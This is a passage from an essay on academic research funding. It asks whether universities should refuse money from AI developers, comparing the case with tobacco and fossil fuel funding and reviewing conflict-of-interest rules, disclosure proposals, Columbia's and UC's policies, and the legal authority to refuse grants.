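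By 2007 there was very strong evidence that the tobacco companies had intended to deceive. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes how whistleblowers and lawsuits revealed that the companies knew smoking was dangerous and addictive, paid for research claiming that tobacco did not cause cancer, and recruited scientific consultants around the world to shape opinion on secondhand smoke. A 1998 legal settlement required three of the industry's research bodies to close, and the 2006 racketeering judgment barred American companies from recreating them. Even opponents of RE-89 accepted much of this. Berkeley's academic freedom committee voted unanimously against the ban but acknowledged that the industry had corrupted academic research.

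In practice it was hard to condemn the tobacco industry without also accusing colleagues. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom accused Glantz of years of false and misleading attacks on his work at UC and of breaching the university's standards of conduct. A ban would not have settled that dispute, and it might have led readers to assume that every UC study with tobacco funding was dishonest.

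The oil industry shows how a company can benefit from accurate research. BP supported Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative, and an internal brief from 2016, quoted in The New Republic, noted that BP benefited when the initiative spread "sound information" that supported effective public policy discussions. The initiative advised BP to be helpful about carbon pricing, which economists could favour for good reasons. But Keith McCoy, a former ExxonMobil lobbyist, said on a recorded call that oil companies supported carbon pricing largely because they did not expect it to pass. Sound research on an efficient carbon price could therefore help a company look constructive while it opposed measures more likely to become law.

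Any sponsor may benefit from accurate research, including a cancer charity that uses a good study to raise money. The argument therefore justifies a ban only with separate evidence that the sponsor means to mislead. RE-89's supporters could cite a federal judgment. Critics of oil funding have relied more on internal documents and journalism. ProPublica and Drilled's *Carbon Captured* reports that oil companies have funded university climate research for more than 30 years, including in the 1990s, when their executives still denied climate change. In some cases the companies could veto projects. Such vetoes are hard to reconcile with the universities' reply that their safeguards preserve academic independence.

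### Academic freedom as something a faculty holds together

People on both sides of the UC debate usually described academic freedom as a right of each professor. Another view, which also has a long history, is that professors hold it collectively as well. Soucek (2026) defends this view in *Individual and Collective Academic Freedom*. He is a law professor at UC Davis and a member of the AAUP committee on academic freedom, but he writes for himself.

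He begins with the AAUP's 1915 declaration, which claimed absolute freedom of thought and inquiry for the academic profession but not absolute freedom of utterance for the individual scholar. Professors judge one another's work when they hire and promote colleagues and review papers. Academic freedom protects a chemist from outsiders partly by letting other chemists decide what counts as competent chemistry, which few people dispute.

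The more controversial part concerns shared governance, the system in which faculty, administrators and trustees run a university together. Soucek argues that the freedom to do research is worth little if other people can close a professor's department or cut off laboratory funds. The faculty therefore needs a real voice in such decisions, and individual professors will sometimes have to accept results they opposed. He also says that academic freedom doesn't give anyone a right to a certain level of laboratory funding.

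Critics such as Keith Whittington of Yale worry that the AAUP is confusing academic freedom with majority rule. Soucek agrees that a majority can violate academic freedom, for example by voting against a colleague because of irrelevant political beliefs. So even on the collective view of academic freedom, a vote alone cannot justify a ban.

Soucek considers a department that votes to boycott another university. He does not discuss refusing an outside funder, but the cases are similar. He thinks the department may condemn that university, end an exchange programme with it, stop recruiting there and decline to co-sponsor its conferences. These are the department's own activities, and it has to decide about them one way or the other. But it may not deny a dissenting professor a travel grant or a sabbatical because she wants to spend it at the boycotted university. Experts in her field should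 judge her project on its scholarly merits.

By the same reasoning, a computer science department could vote to keep an AI developer out of its industrial affiliate programme or decline a gift meant for the whole department. It would have more difficulty blocking a grant to one professor. Soucek would not let a department refuse to approve a sabbatical because of its boycott, even though sabbaticals need official approval. This weakens the argument, which a supporter of the ban might make, that the university's signature makes a grant a collective act, like co-sponsoring a conference. His account therefore gives little support to a faculty vote that blocks a colleague's sponsored research because the faculty disapprove of the company.

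Professional standards may provide a better argument for such a vote. UC's academic freedom policy gives "the faculty as a body" authority over these standards. The Senate's academic freedom committee cited this policy against RE-89 because it did not want the Regents to judge research. But a school of public health could invoke the same policy to judge tobacco-sponsored studies of smoking professionally unacceptable. All six tobacco bans listed in RE-89's background paper were at individual schools of medicine or public health, with two at Harvard and one each at Johns Hopkins, Arizona, Emory and Ohio State. Computer scientists could claim similar expertise about company-sponsored tests of AI models, but not about a historian's grant from the same company.

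The collective view also counts against RE-89, because a regent proposed it and the faculty's representatives opposed it. Under the AAUP's principles, those who run a university should follow the faculty's judgement on research except in rare cases and for compelling reasons. The justification in RE-89 was almost exactly this exception. The collective view would have favoured the ban at UC San Francisco, where most of the faculty who voted wanted it.

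### Corporate funding and the independence of universities

Healy, Eaton and colleagues (2026) give faculties a further reason to want the power of refusal. In *How Decades of Corporate Capture Enabled Today's Assault on Universities*, published in *Energy Research & Social Science*, they argue that corporate funding has weakened universities as institutions. By their account, fossil fuel companies, libertarian donors and conservative think tanks spent fifty years placing sympathetic scholars in American universities and building research centres beyond the faculty's control. They say this weakened universities' defences against outside pressure and left them vulnerable in 2025, when the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research grants and investigated at least 75 institutions. They add that losing federal money makes universities more dependent on private donors.

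The Guardian reports that six fossil fuel companies gave American universities more than $700 million between 2010 and 2020, and that some of the agreements gave outsiders control over hiring and curricula. The industrialist David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology more than $185 million and was a lifetime member of its highest governing body. The Academic Freedom Index scores universities' institutional autonomy from 0 to 4, and the score for American universities fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025.

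It is much harder to show that the donations helped cause the fall. The government could pressure universities because they relied on federal grants, and a university with no corporate donors would have been exposed in the same way. Princeton had cut ties with certain fossil fuel companies and still lost $4 million in federal climate grants. A more modest claim is plausible, namely that administrators who already let donors bypass the faculty are more willing to make a similar deal with a government. Ryan Wishart, a co-author, told Grist that tight budgets had made universities more willing to accept such arrangements. Healy and colleagues call for systematic research into the subject.

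They want faculty committees to review major gifts in advance and refuse those that threaten academic freedom. Healy told The Guardian that disclosure alone lets people see a deal but not stop it. Healy recommends as a model a policy from the campaign UnKoch My Campus, under which universities would publish donor agreements and reject gifts that give donors influence over hiring or teaching. Many defenders of individual choice could accept such a rule, because it is based on the terms of a gift and would apply to any donor.

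The authors trust faculty senates and unions with this power because these bodies lack the financial ties that make university leaders cautious. UC's experience with RE-89 casts some doubt on that view, and professors can depend on outside sponsors more directly than trustees do. Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Brown University who was not involved in the study, saw a different limit to its remedies, noting that the University of Texas is subject to a state legislature with deep ties to the oil industry.

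### Bans that other funders demanded

Some universities adopted tobacco rules under pressure from Cancer Research UK, a charity that is one of the country's main funders of health research. *Conflicted and confused*, an analysis of research funding at leading British universities, describes how the charity wanted to avoid links with the tobacco industry through the institutions it supported, and agreed a protocol with Universities UK, which represents the universities. According to the protocol, universities would not wish to support an industry whose products seriously damage health. It also required them to develop criteria for accepting research money and normally to reveal its source.

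The resulting rules were often very short. Some universities stated only that they did not accept research funding from the tobacco industry. It was unclear whether this covered the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which gave out $80 million a year from Philip Morris's revenue, or independent makers of e-cigarettes. Nor was it clear whether the rules applied to scholarships, student placements and philanthropic gifts. The protocol did not address other industries whose products do comparable harm.

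Some scientific journals added to the pressure by refusing research funded by the tobacco industry, which would leave researchers who took the money with fewer places to publish. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* explains why that Japanese journal stopped considering such research and lists others that had done the same, including the British Medical Journal and PLoS Medicine.

UC gave up a grant from the American Legacy Foundation, and UC's faculty welfare committee described conditions like the foundation's as an attempt to "blackmail" the university. The word seems too strong, since a charity is as free as a tobacco company to decide whom it supports. Such conditions do, however, restrict professors who never asked for the charity's money. They also give administrators a practical reason for a ban, because a university can refuse tobacco money to protect a larger grant without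 taking an official position on the industry's morals. But bans adopted for this reason depend on which industries offend a powerful funder, so equally harmful companies may escape them.

Research charities do not yet seem to have mounted a comparable campaign against AI developers, and some foundations have joined Anthropic's programme for distributing credits. If a major medical charity refused to support universities that took AI developers' money, a vice-chancellor might quickly adopt a ban, whatever the merits of the argument about AI.

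### Which parts of the tobacco case apply to AI developers

Campaigners have tried to extend the case against tobacco money to oil companies. According to Hiltner (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, campaigns that had asked universities to sell oil shares began in about 2020 to ask them to reject oil companies' funding as well. The philosopher Craig Callender calls this "divestment 2.0" in Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*. In April 2026 a coalition of campaign groups publicised a study recommending that universities treat oil companies like tobacco companies (summarised in CAAD's *A Billion Little Lies* (2026)). Extending the argument to AI developers would require showing that they resemble tobacco companies in the ways that justified RE-89.

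RE-89 relied partly on proof that the tobacco companies had used university research to deceive the public. No court has found that a frontier AI developer has done the same. A university that wanted to copy RE-89's reasoning would have to identify the deception and produce evidence for it. A belief that a company is reckless, or that it exaggerates what its models can do, would not be enough. The tobacco companies had also acted together, partly through joint research bodies, which is why RE-89 could condemn them "as an industry". Evidence against OpenAI would not justify refusing money from Anthropic or Google.

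AI also differs from tobacco in the harm the product does. Cigarettes cause disease when people use them as the manufacturer intends. AI models have many uses, and scientists want access to them for their own work, which was never true of cigarettes. Some people believe that advanced AI could do far more damage than smoking has. They may be right, but a ban for that reason would face the objection about institutional orthodoxy. Oil companies fall in between, because their product is useful and the damage from burning it is well established.

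The argument about the sponsor's interest in the findings applies much better to AI developers. A developer has a stake in tests of its own models and in research on how governments should respond to AI, such as the trials that Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund will pay for. It has much less reason to care what a biologist using free credits discovers about a rare disease.

A university could therefore borrow RE-89's structure without accusing anyone of fraud. It could refuse developers' money for studies of their own models and of AI's effects on society, and let researchers take it for everything else. It would need to draft the rule carefully, because RE-89's clause about affiliates, if copied word for word, would cover Google's parent company, Alphabet, and every other business that Alphabet controls.

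Such a rule would stop developers from paying academics to study the risks of their products, which their critics often want them to do. Defenders of the companies can also point to a real difference from tobacco. Anthropic's fund openly starts from the premise that AI may disrupt people's working lives, while the tobacco companies spent decades hiding what they knew about smoking and paying scientists to deny its dangers.

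But the tobacco industry also paid for research on smoking and health, and that research was part of the deception. Even if every study were honest, a developer that funded risk research could gain a reputation for responsibility and some influence over which risks academics study. For example, a fund for policies that cushion AI's economic effects is more likely to pay for a trial of retraining than for a study of whether companies should release their models more slowly. Healy told Grist about a similar pattern in energy research, "a slow drift toward market-friendly climate solutions".

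This rejoinder gives universities a reason to be cautious, but it does not show that AI developers are acting in bad faith. Critics would also object if the companies funded no risk research at all, so the funding alone cannot show bad faith. Better evidence would be who chooses the projects, whether unwelcome results are published, and what the company says internally about why it is paying. Outsiders learned the tobacco companies' reasons only from internal documents that came out through whistleblowers and litigation. By the time RE-89's supporters could cite those documents, the industry had been using research to mislead the public for decades.

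## The case for accepting support under conditions

A university can accept a sponsor's money under conditions that protect the research from the sponsor's influence, without first having to prove bad faith. American research universities already have staff who set such conditions, because the federal government requires universities to deal with conflicts of interest.

### The federal rules on conflicts of interest

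The most detailed rule applies to research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A university that applies for a grant must enforce the rule for every investigator on the project. Anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research counts as an investigator, whatever their job title, so a doctoral student can be one.

Investigators first tell the university about any significant financial interests, their own or those of their spouses and dependent children, that appear related to the investigators' university work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018) sets the threshold at $5,000. For a publicly traded company, investigators add what it paid them in the past twelve months to the value of any shares they own, and disclose a total above $5,000. For a private company, they disclose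 pay above $5,000 and any shares at all. A professor with $4,000 of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and no other income from it would not have to disclose the stock, but a professor with $100 of stock in a privately held developer would. Income from patents and copyrights also counts, and investigators must report work-related travel that a company pays for, whatever it cost.

Investigators must disclose their financial interests by the time they apply for the grant and update the disclosure every year. They must report any new interest to the university within 30 days, according to *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

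Officials chosen by the university then decide whether there is a conflict. An interest is related to the research if the research could affect the interest or the finances of the company concerned. A related interest is a conflict if it could "directly and significantly" affect how the investigators design, conduct or report the research. Officials do not need to find that a researcher has done anything wrong or that the money has changed a result.

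If there is a conflict, the university must have a plan for managing it before spending any of the grant. NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest* gives examples of what a plan may contain. The university can make the investigator disclose the conflict in papers and talks, or to study participants. It can change the research plan, remove the investigator from some or all of the project, or have independent reviewers monitor the research. It can also require the investigator to sell shares or end the relationship with the company. A university that accepts support under conditions can therefore still refuse it, but it does so because a particular tie threatens a particular study, whatever it thinks of the company.

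The university reports the conflict to NIH. If a senior researcher has the conflict, the university must also make the basic facts public, including the company's name and the approximate value of the interest. If the university finds that it missed a conflict, or that an investigator failed to disclose one, it has 120 days to review whether the research was biased, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

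The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a similar rule with higher thresholds. Under NSF's *Recipient Standards*, investigators need not disclose payments of up to $10,000 over twelve months, or shares worth up to $10,000 if they amount to no more than 5 per cent of the company. The university's reviewers may allow a conflict without conditions if conditions would be ineffective or unfair and the benefits of the research outweigh the risk, but the university must then inform NSF's lawyers. NSF plans to replace the guide that contains this rule, but the guide was still in force in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*.

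Neither agency set out to discourage ties with industry. The Department of Health and Human Services introduced the current version of the health rule in *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), where it said it wanted to make such ties easier by making them more transparent. They were already common, and the department cited surveys in which the share of academic researchers with industry relationships rose from 28 per cent in 1996 to 52.8 per cent in 2007. Some critics objected that too little research showed that conflicts of interest had harmed federally funded science. The department accepted that the research was limited, but replied that the rule was meant to prevent bias and did not depend on proof that bias had occurred. A university could give the same answer to an AI developer that objected to special conditions on the ground that it had done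 nothing wrong.

### Three kinds of support from the same developer

The federal rules concern researchers' personal finances, so they cover only some of the support AI developers provide. A scientist might have an NIH grant to test whether chatbots give patients safe medical advice, while the developer of one of those chatbots also wants to support her.

If the developer pays her $8,000 a year for consulting, she must tell her university. Her findings could affect the developer's finances, so the fee is related to the research. The university would have good reason to find a conflict of interest, since she chooses the test questions and scores the answers. It might have a colleague with no ties to the company do the scoring, or tell her to give up the consulting. If NSF had funded the study instead, she might not have had to disclose the fee, because it is below $10,000.

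Suppose the developer instead gives her university $1 million to extend the study to more illnesses, and pays her no fee. The federal definition of a significant financial interest excludes the salary her university pays her, even if the grant covers part of it. An $8,000 fee can therefore lead to a management plan, while a $1 million grant may fall outside the rule. Yet the grant could easily matter more to her, because it might pay her students and keep her laboratory open. She would also know that an unflattering paper could make the company less willing to renew it.

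She would still have to report the grant to NIH among her other sources of support. But the duty to judge, manage and publicise a conflict applies only to personal interests. If the developer were the study's only funder, the NIH rule would not apply to the study unless the university had chosen to extend it.

Free credits are harder to classify. If the developer gives her $50,000 in credits for the project, it is not paying her for a service, so the credits do not clearly fit any of the health rule's categories. NSF's definition covers anything of monetary value. The University of California's *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest*, which applies the NSF rule on its campuses, includes any "consideration with value" worth more than $10,000 from a single company. One official could decide that this covers credits in a researcher's own account, while another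 could reasonably treat them as laboratory supplies, like a free box of test tubes.

Both agencies already expect disclosure of such support for other reasons. If a university discovers that the leader of an NSF project failed to disclose an in-kind contribution, it must report the contribution within 30 days. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH expects senior researchers to disclose every resource that supports their research, even those with no monetary value. Universities with federal funding therefore collect much of the information they would need to review grants and credits for conflicts of interest. Whenever a researcher is evaluating a supporter's products, the university could send that information to the officials who review consulting fees. This would be the simplest reform, and it would not require a new federal rule, because the existing one lets universities adopt stricter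 policies and manage other kinds of conflict.

Some personal interests would still be hard to catch. A doctoral student who hopes to work for the developer has a strong reason not to offend it, but has nothing to disclose until the company pays her. The Department of Health and Human Services deliberately left non-financial conflicts out of its rule. It also warned that payments below the $5,000 threshold can still create a conflict.

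### When the university has the conflict

The university officials who judge researchers' conflicts of interest work for an institution that may have a conflict of its own. It might own shares in an AI developer or hope for a large gift from the company. It would then gain if its researchers found the company's models safe, and its officials might be slow to impose conditions that annoyed the company.

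The 2011 rule does not cover these institutional conflicts. The department promised only to consider the issue, according to Mondaq's *HHS Issues Long Awaited Final Rule*. Some universities review such conflicts themselves. At Columbia University, the fundraising and technology licensing offices disclose potential conflicts, including company gifts above $500,000, for review by a committee of faculty from several disciplines (Columbia University, 2026).

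Suppose a university's endowment owns part of a developer whose models one of its laboratories is testing. The laboratory could disclose the investment in its papers, and reviewers from another university could check its methods. The university could also sell the shares, which would remove the conflict of interest without restricting anyone's research. Columbia has a policy against direct investment in publicly traded oil and gas companies, but its faculty may still take research money from them. Columbia adopted that policy because of climate change, but another university could adopt a similar one for AI developers to avoid conflicts of interest in its research.

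A ban on research funding would not stop a university from profiting from favourable findings if it kept its shares in the developer.

### California's special review for tobacco money

After the University of California's faculty representatives rejected a ban on tobacco funding in 2007, the Regents adopted Policy 2309 instead. The policy, which took effect that September, requires scientists to review a proposal before the university sends it to a tobacco company, or to a body that a tobacco company largely controls or that acts on its behalf. UC's *Proposals to the Tobacco Industry* describes a procedure in which a campus committee examines the proposal and sends the campus's chancellor a written report with its recommendations. The chancellor approves or rejects the request in writing and informs the researcher, UC's president and the Regents. The president's office must then publish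 the decision online.

The policy makes tobacco money harder to apply for because of its source. The Academic Senate's 2005 resolution forbids departments to do this, but it makes an exception for the Regents, and the faculty's representatives wanted the review. The University of California's *Tobacco* records that the Senate's Assembly supported the review in May 2007, the same month it rejected the ban. Evidently the Assembly's members did not think every burden on a professor's choice of funder violated academic freedom.

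Peer review can catch a weak or slanted design before a company has paid for the study. It is less useful against choices that researchers make after the data come in, such as pooling results from different workplaces, which made the tobacco industry's 16 Cities Study misleading. It also does not answer the complaint that tobacco companies used good science to gain respectability, since a committee that approves only excellent proposals gives such companies research they can boast about.

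Publicity may affect tobacco grants more than the scientific review does. A chancellor whose approval of a grant will appear online has a reason to read the proposal carefully, and a professor may decide that the grant is not worth the trouble. We can't tell from the published decisions how often that happens, because a professor who gives up early never receives one. Some people support the review because it leaves researchers free to choose, and these withdrawals should worry them, since a slow enough review can have the same effect as a ban.

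The procedure would be unmanageable if a university applied it to everything that AI developers offer. UC researchers received about 108 tobacco-related awards in the twelve years before the policy, whereas Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 discounted seats in a single announcement. A university would have to reserve special review for large awards, or for research in which the developer has a stake. It would also have to decide which funders the procedure covers. UC warns its campuses that tobacco money can come from subsidiaries with no obvious link to the industry, and it keeps a list to help them. A similar list for AI would need constant revision if it included every foundation that passes on a developer's credits.

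### Columbia's report on fossil fuel money

Columbia reached its position after a longer inquiry than most universities have attempted. In 2024, after some students and faculty had asked the university to stop taking research money from fossil fuel companies, its president set up a committee of 13 people from fields including climate science, engineering, law and journalism. The committee also ran a survey, and 181 people answered the main questions. About half opposed taking the money, 30 per cent would accept it under conditions and 13 per cent unconditionally. Anyone at Columbia could respond, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented.

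In June 2026 the committee recommended against a ban, mainly to protect academic freedom. In many fields researchers cannot do the work they choose without money, so the committee treated access to funders as part of that freedom, much as Stanford's committee had. It also thought working with the companies had benefits, such as research on carbon capture, access to industry data, and jobs for students.

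The Columbia committee saw no workable way to separate acceptable fossil fuel companies from unacceptable ones. The same company may drill for oil and own wind farms, and companies and projects change over time. The committee also worried about singling out one industry when people could object to others, including technology, pharmaceuticals and weapons. One graduate student asked why Columbia should target Chevron but not Facebook. The committee shared the goal of having fossil fuel money support only sustainability research, but it declined to require this because officials would have had to judge each project.

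Columbia's committee allowed for stricter treatment in one case, saying that a senior advisory group should consider safeguards for a fossil fuel company if a court ruled against it on a matter directly relevant to Columbia's research. Opponents of tobacco funding at UC had used a court judgment to argue for refusal, but Columbia's committee would treat one as a reason to consider further conditions.

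Fossil fuel companies supplied 0.1 per cent of Columbia's sponsored research funding between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years, and about 3 per cent of gifts for research and other academic activities. In Columbia University's *Report Upholds Values of Academic Freedom and Recommends Additional Transparency* (2026), the committee's leaders said that these small shares were not a primary factor in their decision. The averages also hide a large difference between units. The Center on Global Energy Policy received more fossil fuel money than all the other units combined, and it got roughly 15 per cent of its funding from the industry in 2025. A university-wide figure for AI developers could similarly mislead by averaging a computer science department with a history department, and it would leave out any credits that the finance office never saw.

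The committee thought that general-purpose gifts carried a greater risk of conflicts of interest than sponsored projects. A sponsored project pays for a particular study, so Columbia can check for conflicts before the work starts, and the resulting papers normally name the sponsor. A general-purpose gift is pooled with other money, so nobody can tell which paper it paid for. As a result, Columbia does not routinely check each project, and authors might not mention the donor. The energy centre receives its fossil fuel money as gifts, most of them general-purpose, and publishes many of its policy papers without peer review.

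An unrestricted gift can still give a donor influence over research. The donor has less formal control, but a centre that needs another gift next year has a reason to keep the donor happy, and readers are less likely to notice the influence. Universities can already turn gifts down, so they could impose their strictest conditions on gifts without interfering much with a professor's freedom to seek a grant.

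Most of Columbia's recommendations concern disclosure. Researchers should name the outside funders of their work, public or private, in every publication and presentation. They should also name the donor of a gift if they can connect it with a particular paper. A centre should disclose more if it takes fossil fuel money, receives it mostly as general-purpose gifts, and publishes some work without peer review. It should say prominently on its website's landing page that it takes the industry's money, and its papers should link to details of its funding. The energy centre was the only unit at Columbia that met all three criteria.

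Since 2014 Columbia had required that centre to list fossil fuel gifts above $500,000 online, and the centre's publications had to name companies that gave $1 million or more over three years. The centre chose to list all its donors. The new committee also wanted Columbia to label funding by industry in its databases, because staff had needed to compile the fossil fuel figures by hand.

The committee concluded that Columbia's safeguards were generally sufficient, and its leaders reported no conclusive evidence of undue influence. It relied on interviews, published research and funding records, which could expose a contract that gave a company too much power but were unlikely to reveal a researcher's private decision to avoid an awkward question. The committee also declined to judge a disputed study of bias at energy centres, including Columbia's own. The evidence therefore supports its conclusion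 better on formal interference than on subtler influence.

Columbia's three criteria would work well for AI. A policy institute that relied on developers' gifts and published its own reports would meet all of them. Many machine learning groups would meet at least the last one, because researchers in that field often circulate papers before anyone has reviewed them.

### Disclosure in philosophy journals

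A journal can require disclosure from every author, not just those at one university. In July 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require it. They noted that ties between philosophers and AI companies had become especially common. According to Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, they wanted authors to disclose grants, consulting, investments, unpaid relationships and "in-kind access to data or models". Their proposal would therefore cover free model credits, which the health rule probably does not.

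O'Connor and Callender argued in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that a company can influence a field without corrupting anyone, by supporting whichever line of research suits it. A soft drinks company might fund work on exercise, for example, and a social media company might fund work on how users spread misinformation rather than how platforms do. Researchers in such a programme may follow every academic norm without knowing that they are helping a publicity campaign. About 170 people had signed the letter when O'Connor and Callender made this argument.

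They called disclosure "one easy first step", though probably not the last. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, asked in the comments what the later steps would be. Greco did not object to disclosure, but pointed out that their historical examples included universities that refused tobacco money and journals that refused to review research with tobacco funding. Callender replied that they were asking only for transparency. He personally thought that cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco, but said there were many policies between disclosure and refusal. UC's special review was one example, and universities could also reform their gift committees or create a body like the ones that review the ethics of experiments.

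Patrick Lin, who signed the letter and also has industry ties, worried about the burden of disclosure, because Lin could probably not work out who had sponsored twenty years of conference trips. O'Connor answered that inconvenience was no reason to leave industry influence hidden, and Callender recalled that drug companies had once paid for doctors' trips to the Bahamas. Another commenter suggested a compromise, a public register of interests that authors would update and refer readers to. It would also cover small ties that seem irrelevant until a researcher changes subject.

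*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and reports taking no money from the industry, makes a more basic criticism. It supports disclosure but objects to the letter's focus on companies. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding, decided in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants. According to the essay, academics have twisted their projects to fit, so the letter's argument applies more strongly to Mellon than to Google. Philosophers also publish far more criticism of AI than praise, and the essay suggests that a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature slightly less lopsided.

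The charge that the letter singles out industry applies more to its emphasis than to its proposal. The essay acknowledges that O'Connor and Callender want all external funding disclosed. Columbia's committee likewise applied its general recommendation to public and private funders, and to nonprofits as well as companies. That seems the right rule for disclosure, since an author can name a foundation in one line.

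Special review costs more than disclosure, and there is a reason to treat companies differently when requiring it. O'Connor argued that industries often become involved in research to protect a dangerous product. Lin replied that religions and political parties also protect things that some people consider dangerous. Both points have some force, but a developer that funds a safety test of its own model has a direct financial stake in the result. A foundation with strong political views may well influence which subjects people study, but it rarely has a product being tested. A university could therefore require disclosure from everyone and reserve special review for funders with a stake in the findings, including any foundation that has one.

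### Whether disclosure is enough

Readers learn from a funding disclosure that a study may be biased, but disclosure does not remove the bias. They can look for confirmation from researchers with no stake in the result, but they cannot tell from the disclosure whether the study is slanted, because an honest author and a dishonest one would print the same sentence. A reader who discounts both equally will be unfair to the honest author and may still trust the dishonest one too much.

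Disclosure notices also become less useful as company support becomes more common. If most of the people who can test advanced models receive credits or grants from developers, nearly every paper will carry a similar disclosure, and readers will struggle to find a disinterested expert.

Disclosure in individual papers does little to limit funders' influence over which subjects are studied. If developers funded only the subjects that suited them, every paper could disclose its funding accurately, and readers still wouldn't learn what research had not been done. Columbia's plan to label funding by industry would help somewhat, because a university could publish how much of its research on a subject relied on companies with an interest in it.

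Disclosure could also lead to informal punishment. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* warns that colleagues may use the disclosures to identify people with AI funding and shun them. If hiring committees rejected such people regardless of their work, individual researchers would bear much of the burden of a ban even though nobody had voted for one. The same essay argues that people who think AI is as harmful as tobacco are unlikely to be satisfied with disclosure, because they would want researchers to stop helping the companies. This is true of critics whose objection is moral, but those who mainly worry about biased research have less reason to demand more than disclosure if other safeguards work.

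Those safeguards depend on disclosure, since a university cannot appoint an independent monitor for a conflict it does not know about. Under the federal health rule, the investigator's report begins the process of managing the conflict, and a notice in the published paper is only the mildest remedy the university can choose.

### Conditions that limit the sponsor's control

A guaranteed right to publish is the easiest of the stronger conditions to adopt. Columbia's statutes forbid the university to sign any agreement, including a gift, contract or grant, that lets an outside party censor, veto or unreasonably delay the publication of research. The statutes allow exceptions, but the committee knew of none that had been approved. Federal conflict-of-interest rules do not include this protection. During the public consultation on the 2011 rule, someone suggested barring researchers with federal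 health funding from agreements that restrict what they can publish. The Department of Health and Human Services replied that this would go beyond the rule's scope.

Columbia's statute binds the university, so it may not cover a consulting contract or confidentiality agreement that a professor signs privately. A researcher who accepts a developer's standard terms online to use free credits may also make promises that no university lawyer has read. To close this gap, a university could forbid its researchers to use company support under terms the university itself could not accept.

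The right to publish protects a study once it exists. To reduce a company's influence over which studies are done, a university could require that a panel of scientists with no ties to the company choose among the proposals. The company would provide the money and perhaps name a broad subject. If the panel also decided on renewals, a researcher would have much less reason to fear that an unwelcome result would end her funding. The company could still close the programme after a run of unwelcome results, so it should commit several years of funding in advance.

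Pooling money from several companies is another way to weaken the link between a company and a researcher. Some graduate students suggested it to Columbia's committee, reasoning that it would dilute each company's influence. It works best when the companies' interests differ. For example, a study that finds one developer's model less safe than another's would please some contributors and annoy others. But all of them might prefer light regulation, and a pool would not dilute an interest they share. Tobacco companies, which had a shared interest, also paid for research through joint bodies.

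Pooling can also make disclosure harder. Columbia's energy centre mixes its general-purpose gifts with other unrestricted money, which is partly why the committee worried about those gifts. A pooled fund for AI research would therefore need to publish what each developer contributed and have outsiders choose the projects. Otherwise it could hide the companies' names without reducing their influence.

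California has run a stronger version of this arrangement for tobacco. Its Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, which UC administers for the state, gets most of its money from a surcharge on cigarettes, so a manufacturer that dislikes the findings cannot withdraw its contribution. A state could fund independent tests of AI models with a similar charge on developers, but this would require legislation because universities cannot impose a tax.

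A university acting alone can set its terms and see whether the developer accepts them. A developer that mainly wants good research gives up little by letting others choose the projects and publish the results. If the developer insists on a veto, the university can decline the money for that reason, without having to decide whether the developer is good or bad for the world.

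## Who has the legal authority to refuse a grant

A university can usually refuse an AI developer's money without giving a reason, so it doesn't need a good one, such as the developer's demand for a veto over publication. A professor who thinks the refusal betrays academic principle can complain to colleagues or a newspaper, but can win in court only if the university has also violated a statute, a constitutional right or a contract. In the United States, a lawsuit against a funding ban would probably fail at a public university and might succeed at some private ones. A professor in Germany would start with a much stronger case.

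### Whose signature the money needs

Universities give particular officials, usually in a research office, the power to sign contracts for sponsored research. A professor's signature alone normally does not bind the university, so an official can stop an award by not signing it. The university's rules may limit when officials can do this. At UC, for example, only the Regents may refuse a funding source on behalf of the whole university.

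A professor cannot make the university accept a gift meant for one laboratory. An AI company could give the money to the professor personally, but it might then count as taxable income, and at a public university it could break state ethics rules on gifts to employees.

A university can restrict a professor's private consulting only through its employment contract with the professor. Employers can limit outside work, and research universities commonly cap the time faculty spend on it. Forbidding consulting for one AI developer would add a new condition of employment, so it would be legally more difficult than declining to sign a grant.

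A professor who clicks to accept an AI developer's terms for free credits may be making a personal contract, or trying to make one for a university that never authorised it. In either case, no university official receives an agreement to refuse, so a university that objects has to instruct the professor not to accept or use the credits.

### Whose academic freedom the Constitution protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against the government, which for this purpose includes state universities but not private ones. Judges have said for decades that the amendment also protects academic freedom, but they disagree about whether that freedom belongs to the scholar or to the university.

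The idea entered Supreme Court opinions in *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957). New Hampshire's attorney general, who was investigating "subversive activities", questioned Paul Sweezy about a guest lecture at the University of New Hampshire. Sweezy refused to answer, and a court held him in contempt. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. The main opinion, by four justices, praised the freedom of teachers and students to inquire but relied on due process, because the attorney general lacked the authority to ask. Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by one colleague, relied on academic freedom. He listed four freedoms "of a university": to determine on academic grounds who may teach, what they may teach, how they teach it, and who may study there.

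Scholars and universities can both cite *Sweezy*. The case concerned an individual, but the only justices who based their votes on academic freedom assigned it to the institution. Sweezy's dispute was not with the university, so the justices did not have to consider a conflict between a scholar and a university. Frankfurter's list of university freedoms also omits research and its funding.

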